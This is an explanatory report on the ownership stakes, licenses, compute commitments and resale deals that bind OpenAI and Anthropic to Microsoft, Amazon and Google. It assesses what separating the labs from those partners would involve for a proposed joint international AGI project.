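# Separating frontier AI labs from their cloud-company owners, partners and investors

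## What ties a frontier lab to a cloud company, and why would a joint international project care?

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability. A hyperscaler runs cloud data centers on the largest scale and rents out computing to customers. The main hyperscalers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and has rented it machines since 2019. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic and also rent it machines, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns DeepMind outright. Separating a lab from its cloud company means undoing some or all of these arrangements. Governments would face this task if they decided to develop the most advanced AI together and take over existing labs to do it, as some researchers have proposed.

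### What a lab needs and who supplies it

Training a model means running huge amounts of text, images and other data through a program that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called the model weights, until the output is good. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable machines can run the model. Both training and inference (running the trained model for users) need accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

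Much of what the public knows about what cloud companies supply to frontier labs comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition. In January 2024 the commission ordered five companies to answer questions about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The companies' evidence stops in September 2024, and staff anonymized or blacked out so much of it that the findings often refer only to "at least one partnership". But staff read internal papers that the companies had never published.

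Some of a lab's needs, such as researchers and data, have little to do with the cloud. Researchers are scarce. One company told the FTC that only a few groups in the world understood how to train a large language model. A lab can collect data from the web, license it from publishers or pay people to produce it. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on the equivalent of about 11 trillion words.

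The other needs are more demanding. Accelerators need buildings with fast networks between the chips, cooling and a very large supply of electricity. Anthropic has signed for up to five gigawatts of new capacity with Amazon and another five with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, according to the Futurum Group analyst note *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. All of this takes capital long before it brings in revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected those of 2025 and 2026 to cost $5 billion or $10 billion. A lab also needs customers, above all businesses, to pay for the next round of spending.

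The hyperscalers already had most of these things when the boom began, including buildings, cash, chips of their own design and long lists of corporate customers. Microsoft's capital spending reached $19 billion in a single quarter of 2024, nearly all of it on cloud and AI. That was more than the $13.75 billion it had reportedly put into OpenAI since 2019. A lab without a cloud partner also had trouble finding machines at any price. In 2023 developers reported waits of several months for accelerators, and one told reporters that nobody could get them without an existing contract or payment in advance.

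When a hyperscaler invested in a lab, the lab also promised to spend a large part of the investment on that hyperscaler's cloud. FTC staff noted that this may have reduced what the investor stood to lose. Besides cloud revenue, the hyperscalers gained early knowledge of what AI data centers would need and a demanding tester for their own chips. At least one also got what it regarded as a "bridge" until its own models caught up.

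By 2026 the labs and the cloud companies depended on each other. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended on September 30, about 11% of Microsoft's total. The labs had also begun to rent computing from more providers. Anthropic, for instance, now rents GPUs from SpaceX. A lab with four providers is harder for any one of them to pressure, but a new owner would have four contracts to deal with.

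### Six kinds of tie

"Partnership" is a loose word for these arrangements, which consist of at least six different things:

- Ownership of shares. A shareholder has a claim on the company's value and usually a vote in its decisions. The two can come apart: Anthropic has a class of non-voting stock whose holders are mainly "strategic business partners", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in order to sell shares to the public.
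- Debt. A lender has a claim to repayment. When Nolan (2026) described Amazon's position in Anthropic for *Fortune* in June, part of it consisted of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may exchange for shares.
- Licenses to models and methods. A license is permission to use technology that somebody else owns. Microsoft has one to OpenAI's intellectual property in models and products through 2032.
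- Compute contracts. The lab rents machines, often with a promise to spend a minimum amount. Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion over a decade to Amazon's chips and cloud.
- Resale of models. The cloud company sells access to the lab's models to its own customers, as Amazon does with Anthropic's Claude on a platform named Bedrock.
- Shared staff, code and data inside one company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and that team, under the name Google DeepMind, builds Google's Gemini models.

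The last kind of tie, unlike the other five, has no contract that anyone could terminate. Where the lab and the cloud company are one firm, that firm employs the researchers and owns their code and training data, so someone would first have to decide what goes and what stays. Independent labs have a milder version of the same tie. FTC staff found at least one partnership in which employees of one company worked inside the other's teams, and one of the companies described these people as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. A contract can require these employees to return to their own company, but they will still have the knowledge they gained.

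Licenses and resale agreements can give a cloud company very different rights, though they look alike from outside because the company offers the lab's model in both cases. A reseller may only pass on customers' requests and take a share of the price, while a licensee may have the right to study the model, build on it or put it into its own products. The FTC study found both kinds of rights, as well as one cloud company that planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Resale can also restrict the lab. At least one agreement effectively stopped a lab from launching a new model on its own service before its partner's cloud had it.

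Changing one kind of tie often leaves the others as they were. The clearest example is the agreement Microsoft and OpenAI reached in April 2026. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* lists Microsoft's license (through 2032) separately from OpenAI's revenue-share payments (through 2030) and Microsoft's shareholding (no end date given). If Microsoft sold all its shares, it would presumably keep the license, unless an unpublished clause links the two.

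Ending a license would not free a lab from its cloud company either. The lab's models would still run in the cloud company's data centers, on software that may work with only one kind of chip. Nvidia's CUDA platform works only with Nvidia's chips, and Amazon's equivalent only with Amazon's. When OpenAI chose Microsoft as its cloud provider in July 2019, it had to move its work to Microsoft's machines. Changes in OpenAI's public code suggest that the move was still going on 17 months later, even though OpenAI was far smaller then and Microsoft wanted the move to happen.

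If Anthropic bought back every share held by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (which committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, according to Nolan), no cloud company would own any part of it. But it would still owe Amazon ten years of spending, and its code would still be written for Amazon's and Google's chips, so in practice it could not move away from them.

The ties are legally distinct, but the companies may have negotiated them as a package. At least one hyperscaler has said publicly that separate teams made separate decisions about its investment and its cloud contract. But FTC staff concluded from internal documents that several companies may have seen the investment and the spending commitment as linked, and one company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the deal. Cutting one tie will therefore probably lead the other side to reopen the rest,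 for example by withdrawing a discount on computing that it gave as an investor.

### The joint international project

A joint international project here means a proposed body, sponsored and overseen by several governments, that would develop the most advanced AI in place of competing companies. No such body exists. The usual target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought models its proposal on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would lead, and other members would have a real say over "a relatively small number of decisions" (*The International AGI Project Series*, 2026). The project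 would hire one or more companies, perhaps OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to do the technical work. Forethought presents the proposal as a tentative sketch that is probably wrong in its specifics.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to companies with shareholders all over the world, rather than having governments run it, and making it as hard as possible for any government to seize those companies. He argues partly that wealthy and powerful shareholders will defend a company's property rights to protect their own stakes. On that view, outside owners are a safeguard, and a joint international project that removed them would need another check on its own power.

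Even with the legal authority and the money to take over a lab, the governments would generally inherit its obligations, and the labs' obligations are enormous. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

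The rights and resources a former partner keeps may matter even more than the lab's obligations to it. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board had just dismissed its chief executive and the company seemed about to collapse, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". He added that Microsoft also had the people, the computing and the data. The two companies have since rewritten their agreement, so the remark is no guide to Microsoft's present rights. But it describes the outcome a joint project would most want to avoid, in which the project acquires the lab and the former partner continues the work without it.

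### Three aims of separation

Separation can serve three aims: independence of decisions, exclusive possession of the most advanced models, and control of the machines. The evidence on the labs' contracts, past break-ups and project designs has to be judged against each aim.

Independence of decisions means that the cloud company cannot steer what the lab trains, what it releases or when it stops. Voting shares and board seats are the most visible threats to it, but less visible rights can matter too. FTC staff found a partnership that entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions, and Microsoft kept receiving information from OpenAI after giving up its observer seat on the board in 2024. Buying out the cloud companies' stakes in Anthropic would do little to change who formally controls it. A trust with no financial stake generally has the authority to elect most of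 the directors, and a single share held by the founders will carry 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. A forced sale could even create new votes, because the cloud companies' non-voting stock generally converts into voting stock when transferred to an unaffiliated buyer. Their remaining influence comes from the computing power and money they provide.

Exclusive possession means that nobody outside the project has the weights of the most advanced models, a right to receive them, or the methods to build equally capable ones. This is the most demanding aim, since one retained copy defeats it. It is also central to the case for a joint project. Forethought wants at least a temporary monopoly on AGI development so that the project can guard the weights more easily, and can slow down or pause for some months at a dangerous stage without a competitor overtaking it. Shareholdings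 hardly matter for this aim, but licenses and shared staff matter a great deal, as does the period a license covers. An old copy matters less as the project's own models improve, but a right to each new model would keep a former partner level with the project for as long as the right lasts.

Whoever controls the machines can decide what runs on the accelerators and can switch them off. Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the project's data centers, chiefly to guard against a takeover by the United States. This control does not require owning a lab. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a project run by the US government alone and points to the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct scarce supplies toward national defense. The government might take up the computing needed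 for frontier training, which would in effect ban such training outside its own project without changing who owns the labs. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it is disputed whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

Making a lab independent can conflict with preventing the training of a rival model. If a project moved a lab out of a hyperscaler's data centers, it would leave a large stock of accelerators with a company that may still have a license and people who know how to use it. In a document the FTC obtained, one cloud company wrote that if its partner defaulted, it could resell the capacity or use it internally. To keep those machines from training a rival model, the project would have to buy them, lease them or restrict their use, which would extend its reach from the lab to the hyperscaler's property.

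## What does Microsoft still hold in OpenAI?

Microsoft still owns about 25% of OpenAI, and it keeps its license and its share of OpenAI's revenue. In April 2026, it gave up the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. That revision of the agreement was at least the third since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Some terms from the earlier versions probably still apply.

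### A license that stopped at AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that OpenAI needed money for computing but did not want to become a product company, so it offered Microsoft a license to some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI built AGI, Microsoft would have no commercial right to it.

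A great deal of money therefore depended on the meaning of AGI. The 2019 contract, which became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's future, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in techyes, *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026). It would be hard to prove in court that a system meets this definition. A 2023 agreement reportedly used a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could earn its earliest investors the maximum profit they were due, about $100 billion in total.

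OpenAI capped what investors could earn. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board put the company's target return at $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion, according to California Insider. The target would rise with inflation and by another 20% a year from 2025. Musk's lawyer noted that the 20% increases alone would more than double it in under four years.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) described this as a possible way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights, and reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. If the profit test was binding, an early declaration would have been hard to defend. But it could still have started a long dispute over whether Microsoft's products were legal, and that possibility gave OpenAI leverage.

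### The crisis of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. By Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would join Microsoft to run a new research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them, and wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

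Microsoft formally decided none of this. Bret Taylor, who chairs the OpenAI foundation, said during the Musk case that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one, according to California Insider. Microsoft's influence came from what it could do if the board refused to give way. Its license let it keep running the existing models, so its own products would have survived OpenAI's collapse. Its job offer would have brought over the people who knew how to build the next model, and they could have continued on the same machines because OpenAI's work already ran in Microsoft's data centers.

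Microsoft needed all of these at once. Without the researchers, the models it licensed would soon have been out of date. If it had hired the researchers but had no license, it would have had to rebuild the models while OpenAI's remaining directors sued over trade secrets.

Microsoft may have had less freedom in 2023 than Nadella's confidence suggested. OpenAI (2025) later announced new terms under which Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI", alone or with other companies. The earlier terms presumably restricted this, so a Microsoft lab staffed by former OpenAI employees might have breached them. If a joint project took over OpenAI and the staff disliked their new employer, Microsoft could repeat its offer to hire them with less legal risk than before. But OpenAI now also rents computing from Oracle and others, so Microsoft could no longer cut off all its computing.

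### October 2025: a quarter of the company and a later end date

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft supported the change, which left it with a stake of roughly 27% that the companies valued at $135 billion. Without OpenAI's most recent funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5%. Both percentages are "as-converted", meaning they are calculated as if every claim that can turn into ordinary shares had already done so.

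The stake has shrunk since then because OpenAI has issued shares to new investors. Microsoft still reported about 27% at the end of March 2026. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June 30, puts the stake at about 25%. By that date Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion it had promised.

For a joint project, Microsoft's license matters more than the size of its stake. The October agreement extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and, for the first time, included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". It also required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. These changes removed most of what OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI, though a verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity and the revenue share.

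OpenAI got more freedom to choose its suppliers. Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, then kept a right of first refusal, which let it claim new computing work before OpenAI could take that work elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

### Amazon's money and the April 2026 amendment

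Microsoft kept one kind of exclusivity. OpenAI could offer its application programming interface (API), which lets developers' programs send requests to its models, only on Azure. In February 2026 this restriction came into conflict with an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI by Amazon, Azure's largest competitor.

Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement on the day of the announcement that nothing between them had changed. Azure remained the only cloud allowed to host "stateless" API calls, in which each request contains everything the model needs and the service stores nothing afterwards. This included calls that came out of OpenAI's work with Amazon. Amazon could presumably offer stateful services, such as an AI agent that keeps files and memory between steps, but a service built with Amazon would have had to send its customers' stateless requests to Microsoft's data centers.

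Two months later, on April 27, the companies dropped the restriction. Neither named Amazon as the reason. There is a good case that Amazon's money forced the change, based on the timing and on how badly the old terms fitted the new investment. But OpenAI had other reasons to want more outlets, and Microsoft also gained from the change. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up exclusivity in return for no longer paying OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's products. Microsoft was also less dependent on one supplier by then. Two days after the amendment, it told investors that more than 10,000 customers had used more than one model on Foundry, its platform for AI developers, which also carries Anthropic's models.

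The terms published in April are short:

- Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032, and the license is now non-exclusive.
- Azure is OpenAI's primary cloud. Products ship there first "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, takes this to mean that Microsoft is unable or unwilling.
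- OpenAI can offer all its products on any cloud.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of revenue as before through 2030, up to a total cap and regardless of its technological progress. Press reports put the percentage at 20%. The companies have not published the cap.
- Microsoft pays no revenue share to OpenAI.

A non-exclusive license lets OpenAI grant comparable rights to other companies, as PPC Land points out. It takes nothing away from Microsoft's own use.

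| | 2019 to September 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | Claim on capped profits; 32.5% before the latest funding rounds | About 27% | About 25% by June 30 |
| License | Technology short of AGI; exclusive by 2025 | Exclusive until AGI; models and products through 2032 | Non-exclusive; models and products through 2032 |
| Cloud | Azure only until January 2025, then first refusal for Microsoft | No first refusal; API still only on Azure | Any cloud; Azure primary and first |
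| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Share of revenue | Same, until a panel verifies AGI | Same percentage through 2030, with a cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Share of resale revenue | Same | None |
| Declaration of AGI | OpenAI's decision alone | Panel must verify | No effect on payments |

*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026), a news report from late July 2026, is almost certainly a late account of the April deal. Malik wrote that the companies had revised their partnership "again", but every term in the article matches the April amendment, including the 2032 and 2030 dates and the end of Microsoft's payments. Microsoft's annual report, dated one day after the article, mentions no July agreement in its note on the OpenAI investment. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the note doesn't mention the April amendment either.

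A joint project would also have to deal with Amazon, a second cloud company among OpenAI's shareholders. If Amazon pays the full $50 billion, it will have invested nearly four times as much as Microsoft, though at a far higher price per share. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, so it would be an investor in both labs if the project merged them.

### What happened to the research methods?

Willison concludes from the phrase about technological progress that the AGI clause no longer applies. That is clearly right about the payments. The license to models and products stopped depending on AGI in October 2025, and the exclusivity that was due to end at AGI is gone. But in April the companies did not mention one other right that was tied to AGI.

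In October OpenAI separated "research" from models and products. It defined research as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", which Microsoft could use until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Research included, for example, models intended only for internal deployment or research. Otherwise it excluded model architecture, model weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models (adjusting a finished model with further training). Microsoft has longer-lasting rights to those.

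The April amendment may have left the research right unchanged, removed its AGI condition but kept the 2030 date, or ended the right altogether. The first seems most likely. The companies called the new terms an amendment, which normally leaves other terms in force, and Microsoft's annual report still treats the October 2025 contract as the main agreement. If so, an AGI declaration could still cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's unreleased models and its methods for building new ones, which would be the most important things for a joint project to protect.

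### The money still flowing

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about 7% of its total. OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion in unpaid bills at the end of that year. Revenue from OpenAI rose to $10 billion in the following quarter, two-thirds above the previous year's quarterly average. Bishop notes that this was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licensing and Surface devices.

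These figures combine payment for computing with OpenAI's revenue share, and 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) notes that the details remain unclear. The split would matter after a takeover. If a project withdrew OpenAI's commercial products, the revenue share would shrink with sales, unless the contract sets a minimum, but the Azure commitment would not shrink.

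Microsoft also has a lot to lose from a separation. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) takes that share from an analysis of the company's filings. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment equals more than a third of Microsoft's $684 billion of contracted future revenue on June 30, 2026, although OpenAI had used some of the commitment by then. Microsoft has also signed $329 billion of leases, mostly for data centers, that have yet to begin. A project that stopped buying from Azure would leave Microsoft paying for buildings without one of its large customers, so Microsoft would resist a full separation even if it had no interest in the models.

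### An example: a takeover in 2028

Suppose a joint project takes over OpenAI on January 1, 2028, keeps it as a legal entity and inherits its contracts unchanged. The change of ownership might give either side a right to terminate those contracts, but the published terms do not cover this.

Microsoft could keep running every OpenAI model released before the takeover. Its rights under the October terms include the weights and the code needed to use them. It would also have the machines, including some with its own Maia 200 chips. Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that these chips were already supporting OpenAI's models. Shutting down OpenAI's own service would therefore not take the models off the market.

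Microsoft could also keep selling the models through Azure and inside products such as its Copilot assistant, and would owe the project nothing from those sales. The project could license the same models to other cloud companies but could not withdraw them from Microsoft. It is not public whether Microsoft could give the weights to another company.

Microsoft's right to modify them is less clear. A right to fine-tuning code would be of little use without permission to fine-tune. The October terms also set limits on computing power that would apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI itself, so Microsoft had some right to build new models from OpenAI's work. Those limits were well above the computing power of the largest training systems of the time. The companies have published neither the limits nor the exact permission, and did not mention either in April. If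 the limits are fixed, they could constrain Microsoft by 2028, because training runs will probably have grown.

Much depends on which models count as OpenAI's intellectual property after the takeover, and on whether the project releases them:

| Model | Microsoft's likely right | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Released in 2027, before the takeover | Use and sale through 2032 | Whether Microsoft must delete its copies afterwards |
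| Released by OpenAI in 2030, under the project | Same, even if the model counts as AGI | What the "safety guardrails" allow OpenAI to withhold |
| Finished in 2029, internal use only | Access, if the research right survived April 2026 | Whether verified AGI would end it |
| Finished in 2031, internal use only | None under the October terms | Whether a later release would bring it under the license |
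| Trained by a separate body that the project sets up | Possibly none | Whether a model built with OpenAI's code or methods still counts as OpenAI's |

The research right would create a problem in the project's first three years. A project concerned about safety would probably keep its most capable models internal, and Microsoft might have a right to those models until the end of 2030. From 2031, Microsoft would have no right to models kept internal, because the license would cover only released models and products.

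The project might escape sooner if OpenAI declared AGI. If the October procedure still exists, verification by the panel would end the research right at once. But the panel might disagree, and the companies have not published who chooses its members. The project could also argue that the guardrails allow it to withhold dangerous models, but that would depend on contract language nobody outside the two companies has seen. Training all new models in a separate body would avoid the license only if Microsoft could not show that the models derived from OpenAI's work, and that would be difficult to ensure if the same researchers built them.

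Buying out the license would be cleaner. Microsoft's annual report includes the standard statement that its research and product development do not materially depend on any single license, but Microsoft would be unlikely to accept a low price because of that. The right price for the shares is also unclear. According to the same report, Microsoft's rights if OpenAI were liquidated differ from its ownership percentage, so Microsoft may be entitled to more or less than a quarter of OpenAI's value.

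The project would also owe Microsoft money for Azure. If OpenAI's payments stayed at $10 billion a quarter, Microsoft would have received about $84 billion between July 2025 and the end of 2027. If all of that counted toward the $250 billion commitment, about $166 billion would remain. The remainder could be higher, because some of the payments are revenue share and some may count toward older commitments. It could be lower if OpenAI's use of Azure keeps growing.

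## What do Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic?

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, slightly more than Microsoft owns of OpenAI, but none of their shares carries a vote. Both companies also rent computing to Anthropic, resell its models and compete with it, Google with its Gemini models and Amazon with Nova. The public knows more about these ties than about Microsoft's ties to OpenAI, because Anthropic had to describe them when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, while OpenAI is still private.

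### The stakes at the listing

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each. According to the final prospectus for the sale, Amazon had 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting Class N shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). By the time the sale closed on November 20, the banks running it had taken up an option on another 147 million shares (Anthropic, 2026), which reduces the stakes to about 14.5% and 13.3%.

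| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Shares held | 1.94 billion | 1.77 billion |
| Stake at listing | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Value at $83 a share | $161 billion | $147 billion |
| Paid so far | About $18 billion | About $33 billion |
| Ownership cap | 12% | 14.99% |
| Notes still to convert | 1.55 billion shares | None |

Amazon invested $18 billion in Anthropic. It lent $8 billion in convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, then bought $10 billion of non-voting preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google invested about $23 billion before Anthropic's listing and another $10 billion at the listing price in a private sale. Nvidia, Microsoft and four other suppliers also bought shares in that sale.

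*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares Anthropic's filings with those of its partners, gives Google's cap as 14.99%. Google is still below its cap, but Amazon appears to be above its own because of how its notes work.

### Who can vote

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes five classes of stock:

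| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on Anthropic's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| F | A company set up by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of all votes on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

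The single Class F share always has enough votes to reach 50.1%, so Anthropic cannot dilute the founders' vote by issuing more stock. The founders' company can decide any general stockholder vote that needs a simple majority, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose.

The trust's power over the rest of the board may be weaker than it looks. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and expects the founders to run Anthropic until enough of them have left. If he is right, anyone seeking Anthropic's cooperation on a joint project would have to persuade the seven founders, because neither Amazon nor Google could secure it.

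### Amazon's convertible notes

Amazon also holds all of Anthropic's outstanding convertible notes. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, takes the details from the final prospectus. The notes work like this:

1. Before the listing, Amazon held notes with $6.2 billion of principal (the amount lent). They convert into a fixed number of Class N shares, 1.84 billion, or about $3.37 a share.
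2. At the listing, notes for 293 million shares converted. So did Amazon's preferred stock, which brought its holding to 1.94 billion shares.
3. The remaining notes, for 1.55 billion shares, became "rollover notes". At the end of each quarter, more of them convert if there is room under the 12% cap.
4. Anthropic repays in cash any notes that have not converted when they fall due.

If all of Amazon's notes were converted into shares, its stake in Anthropic would rise to 23.6%. Anthropic would issue new shares for the notes, increasing Amazon's holding from 1.94 billion to 3.48 billion shares and the total from 13.22 billion to 14.77 billion.

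Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding shares despite a 12% cap, almost certainly because the cap is measured against a larger total. Amazon's preferred stock alone became about 1.64 billion shares, or 12.4% of the 13.22 billion outstanding. If the cap counted only outstanding shares, no notes could have converted at the listing, but some did. The larger total probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised to employees and others but not yet issued. Amazon's current holding is 12% of about 16.1 billion shares, and Cape Fear Advisors counts 18.1 billion when it includes every share Anthropic's plans and contracts could require it to issue.

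The cap also restrains Amazon less than it seems to, because Amazon could have waived it for the listing and chose not to. It may have wanted to keep its stake small enough for regulators and accountants to treat it as a passive investor. Keeping the cap could cost Amazon a lot of money, because the remaining notes represent about $5.2 billion of principal but convert into shares worth about $128 billion at the listing price. Those shares would all fit under the cap only if the total share count grew to about 29 billion. Amazon is very unlikely to accept repayment instead, so it will probably waive the cap or sell some of its existing shares before the notes fall due.

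At $83 a share, buying Amazon out would cost about $289 billion, including its notes as well as its shares. The listing gave both sides a market price to work from. Before that, on September 30, Amazon had valued its notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic had valued them at $130.5 billion.

### What Anthropic owes the clouds

Anthropic has promised minimum payments to three cloud companies, whether or not it uses the computing. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists the amounts in the version of the prospectus filed on November 2:

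| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Microsoft's minimum had risen to $47.2 billion in the final prospectus, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

These are called take-or-pay contracts. If Anthropic had used only $80 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would still owe Amazon the other $30 billion. Anthropic can end any of the three contracts if the supplier fails to fix a serious breach (AIStockWire, *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion*, 2026). It can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. It has no general right to leave if it finds a better supplier or wants to train fewer models.

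The three minimums make up about 31% of the $895 billion that Anthropic had committed to computing and infrastructure by November. Most of the rest is committed to other companies, including SpaceX and Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic. Anthropic's table of obligations leaves out another $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's TPUs that it expects to use between 2028 and 2031.

Anthropic can meet its commitments for now. It had $69.8 billion of them falling due in the year after September 30, and $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before any money from the listing. Its ability to pay in later years depends on continued growth. A joint project that took over Anthropic and deliberately slowed its commercial business would have the same bills and less revenue to pay them.

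### Selling Claude through the clouds

Many businesses buy Claude through an account they already have with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which handles the sale and keeps a fee. According to Lichtenberg, sales through these marketplaces made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026. The share was 48% in the first half of 2026, which implies that it fell to roughly 40% in the third quarter. This shows that the share can fall while revenue grows, but one quarter is too little to show that Anthropic is becoming less dependent on the cloud companies.

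Anthropic's fees to the cloud companies and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Lichtenberg cites. Anthropic told investors that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate". For example, Google could see what a bank pays for Claude on Google Cloud and offer the bank Gemini for less. This visibility does not extend to Anthropic's direct sales or to sales through another company's cloud.

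If a joint project ended resale, it would cut off this information and the fees. It would also have to persuade the customers to open accounts with the project, and some might find it easier to switch to another model on the cloud they already use.

### Influence without votes

Amazon and Google are formally passive investors in Anthropic. Their shares have no votes, so any influence they have must come by other means. An earlier Data Center Dynamics report, *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*, found that Google also had no board seat and no right to send a board observer.

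Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and that the resulting conflicts of interest are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It warned that the cloud companies might prioritize their own computing needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon has also invested in OpenAI. Anthropic also warned that the cloud companies could learn things about its operations that would help their own AI businesses.

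Companies write such warnings broadly, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings aren't evidence that Amazon or Google has done any of this. But the methods are realistic, and a cloud company could use them without owning shares or sitting on the board. For example, it could delay a model by delivering new chips to Anthropic three months late.

Conditional investments also give Google and Amazon influence over Anthropic. In April 2026 Google agreed to invest $10 billion at once and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets, as reported in Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Amazon made a similar deal that month, with $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion later, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. The contracts became public with the listing. Google's later payments depend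 on Anthropic's revenue and Amazon's on computing capacity, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), but Anthropic blacked out the actual numbers.

These conditions encourage Anthropic to grow without Amazon or Google having to ask. If Anthropic held back a new model for six months because it seemed dangerous, its revenue might miss a target, and Google could then withhold its money. Amazon's condition probably gives Anthropic a reason to expand on Amazon's machines rather than another company's.

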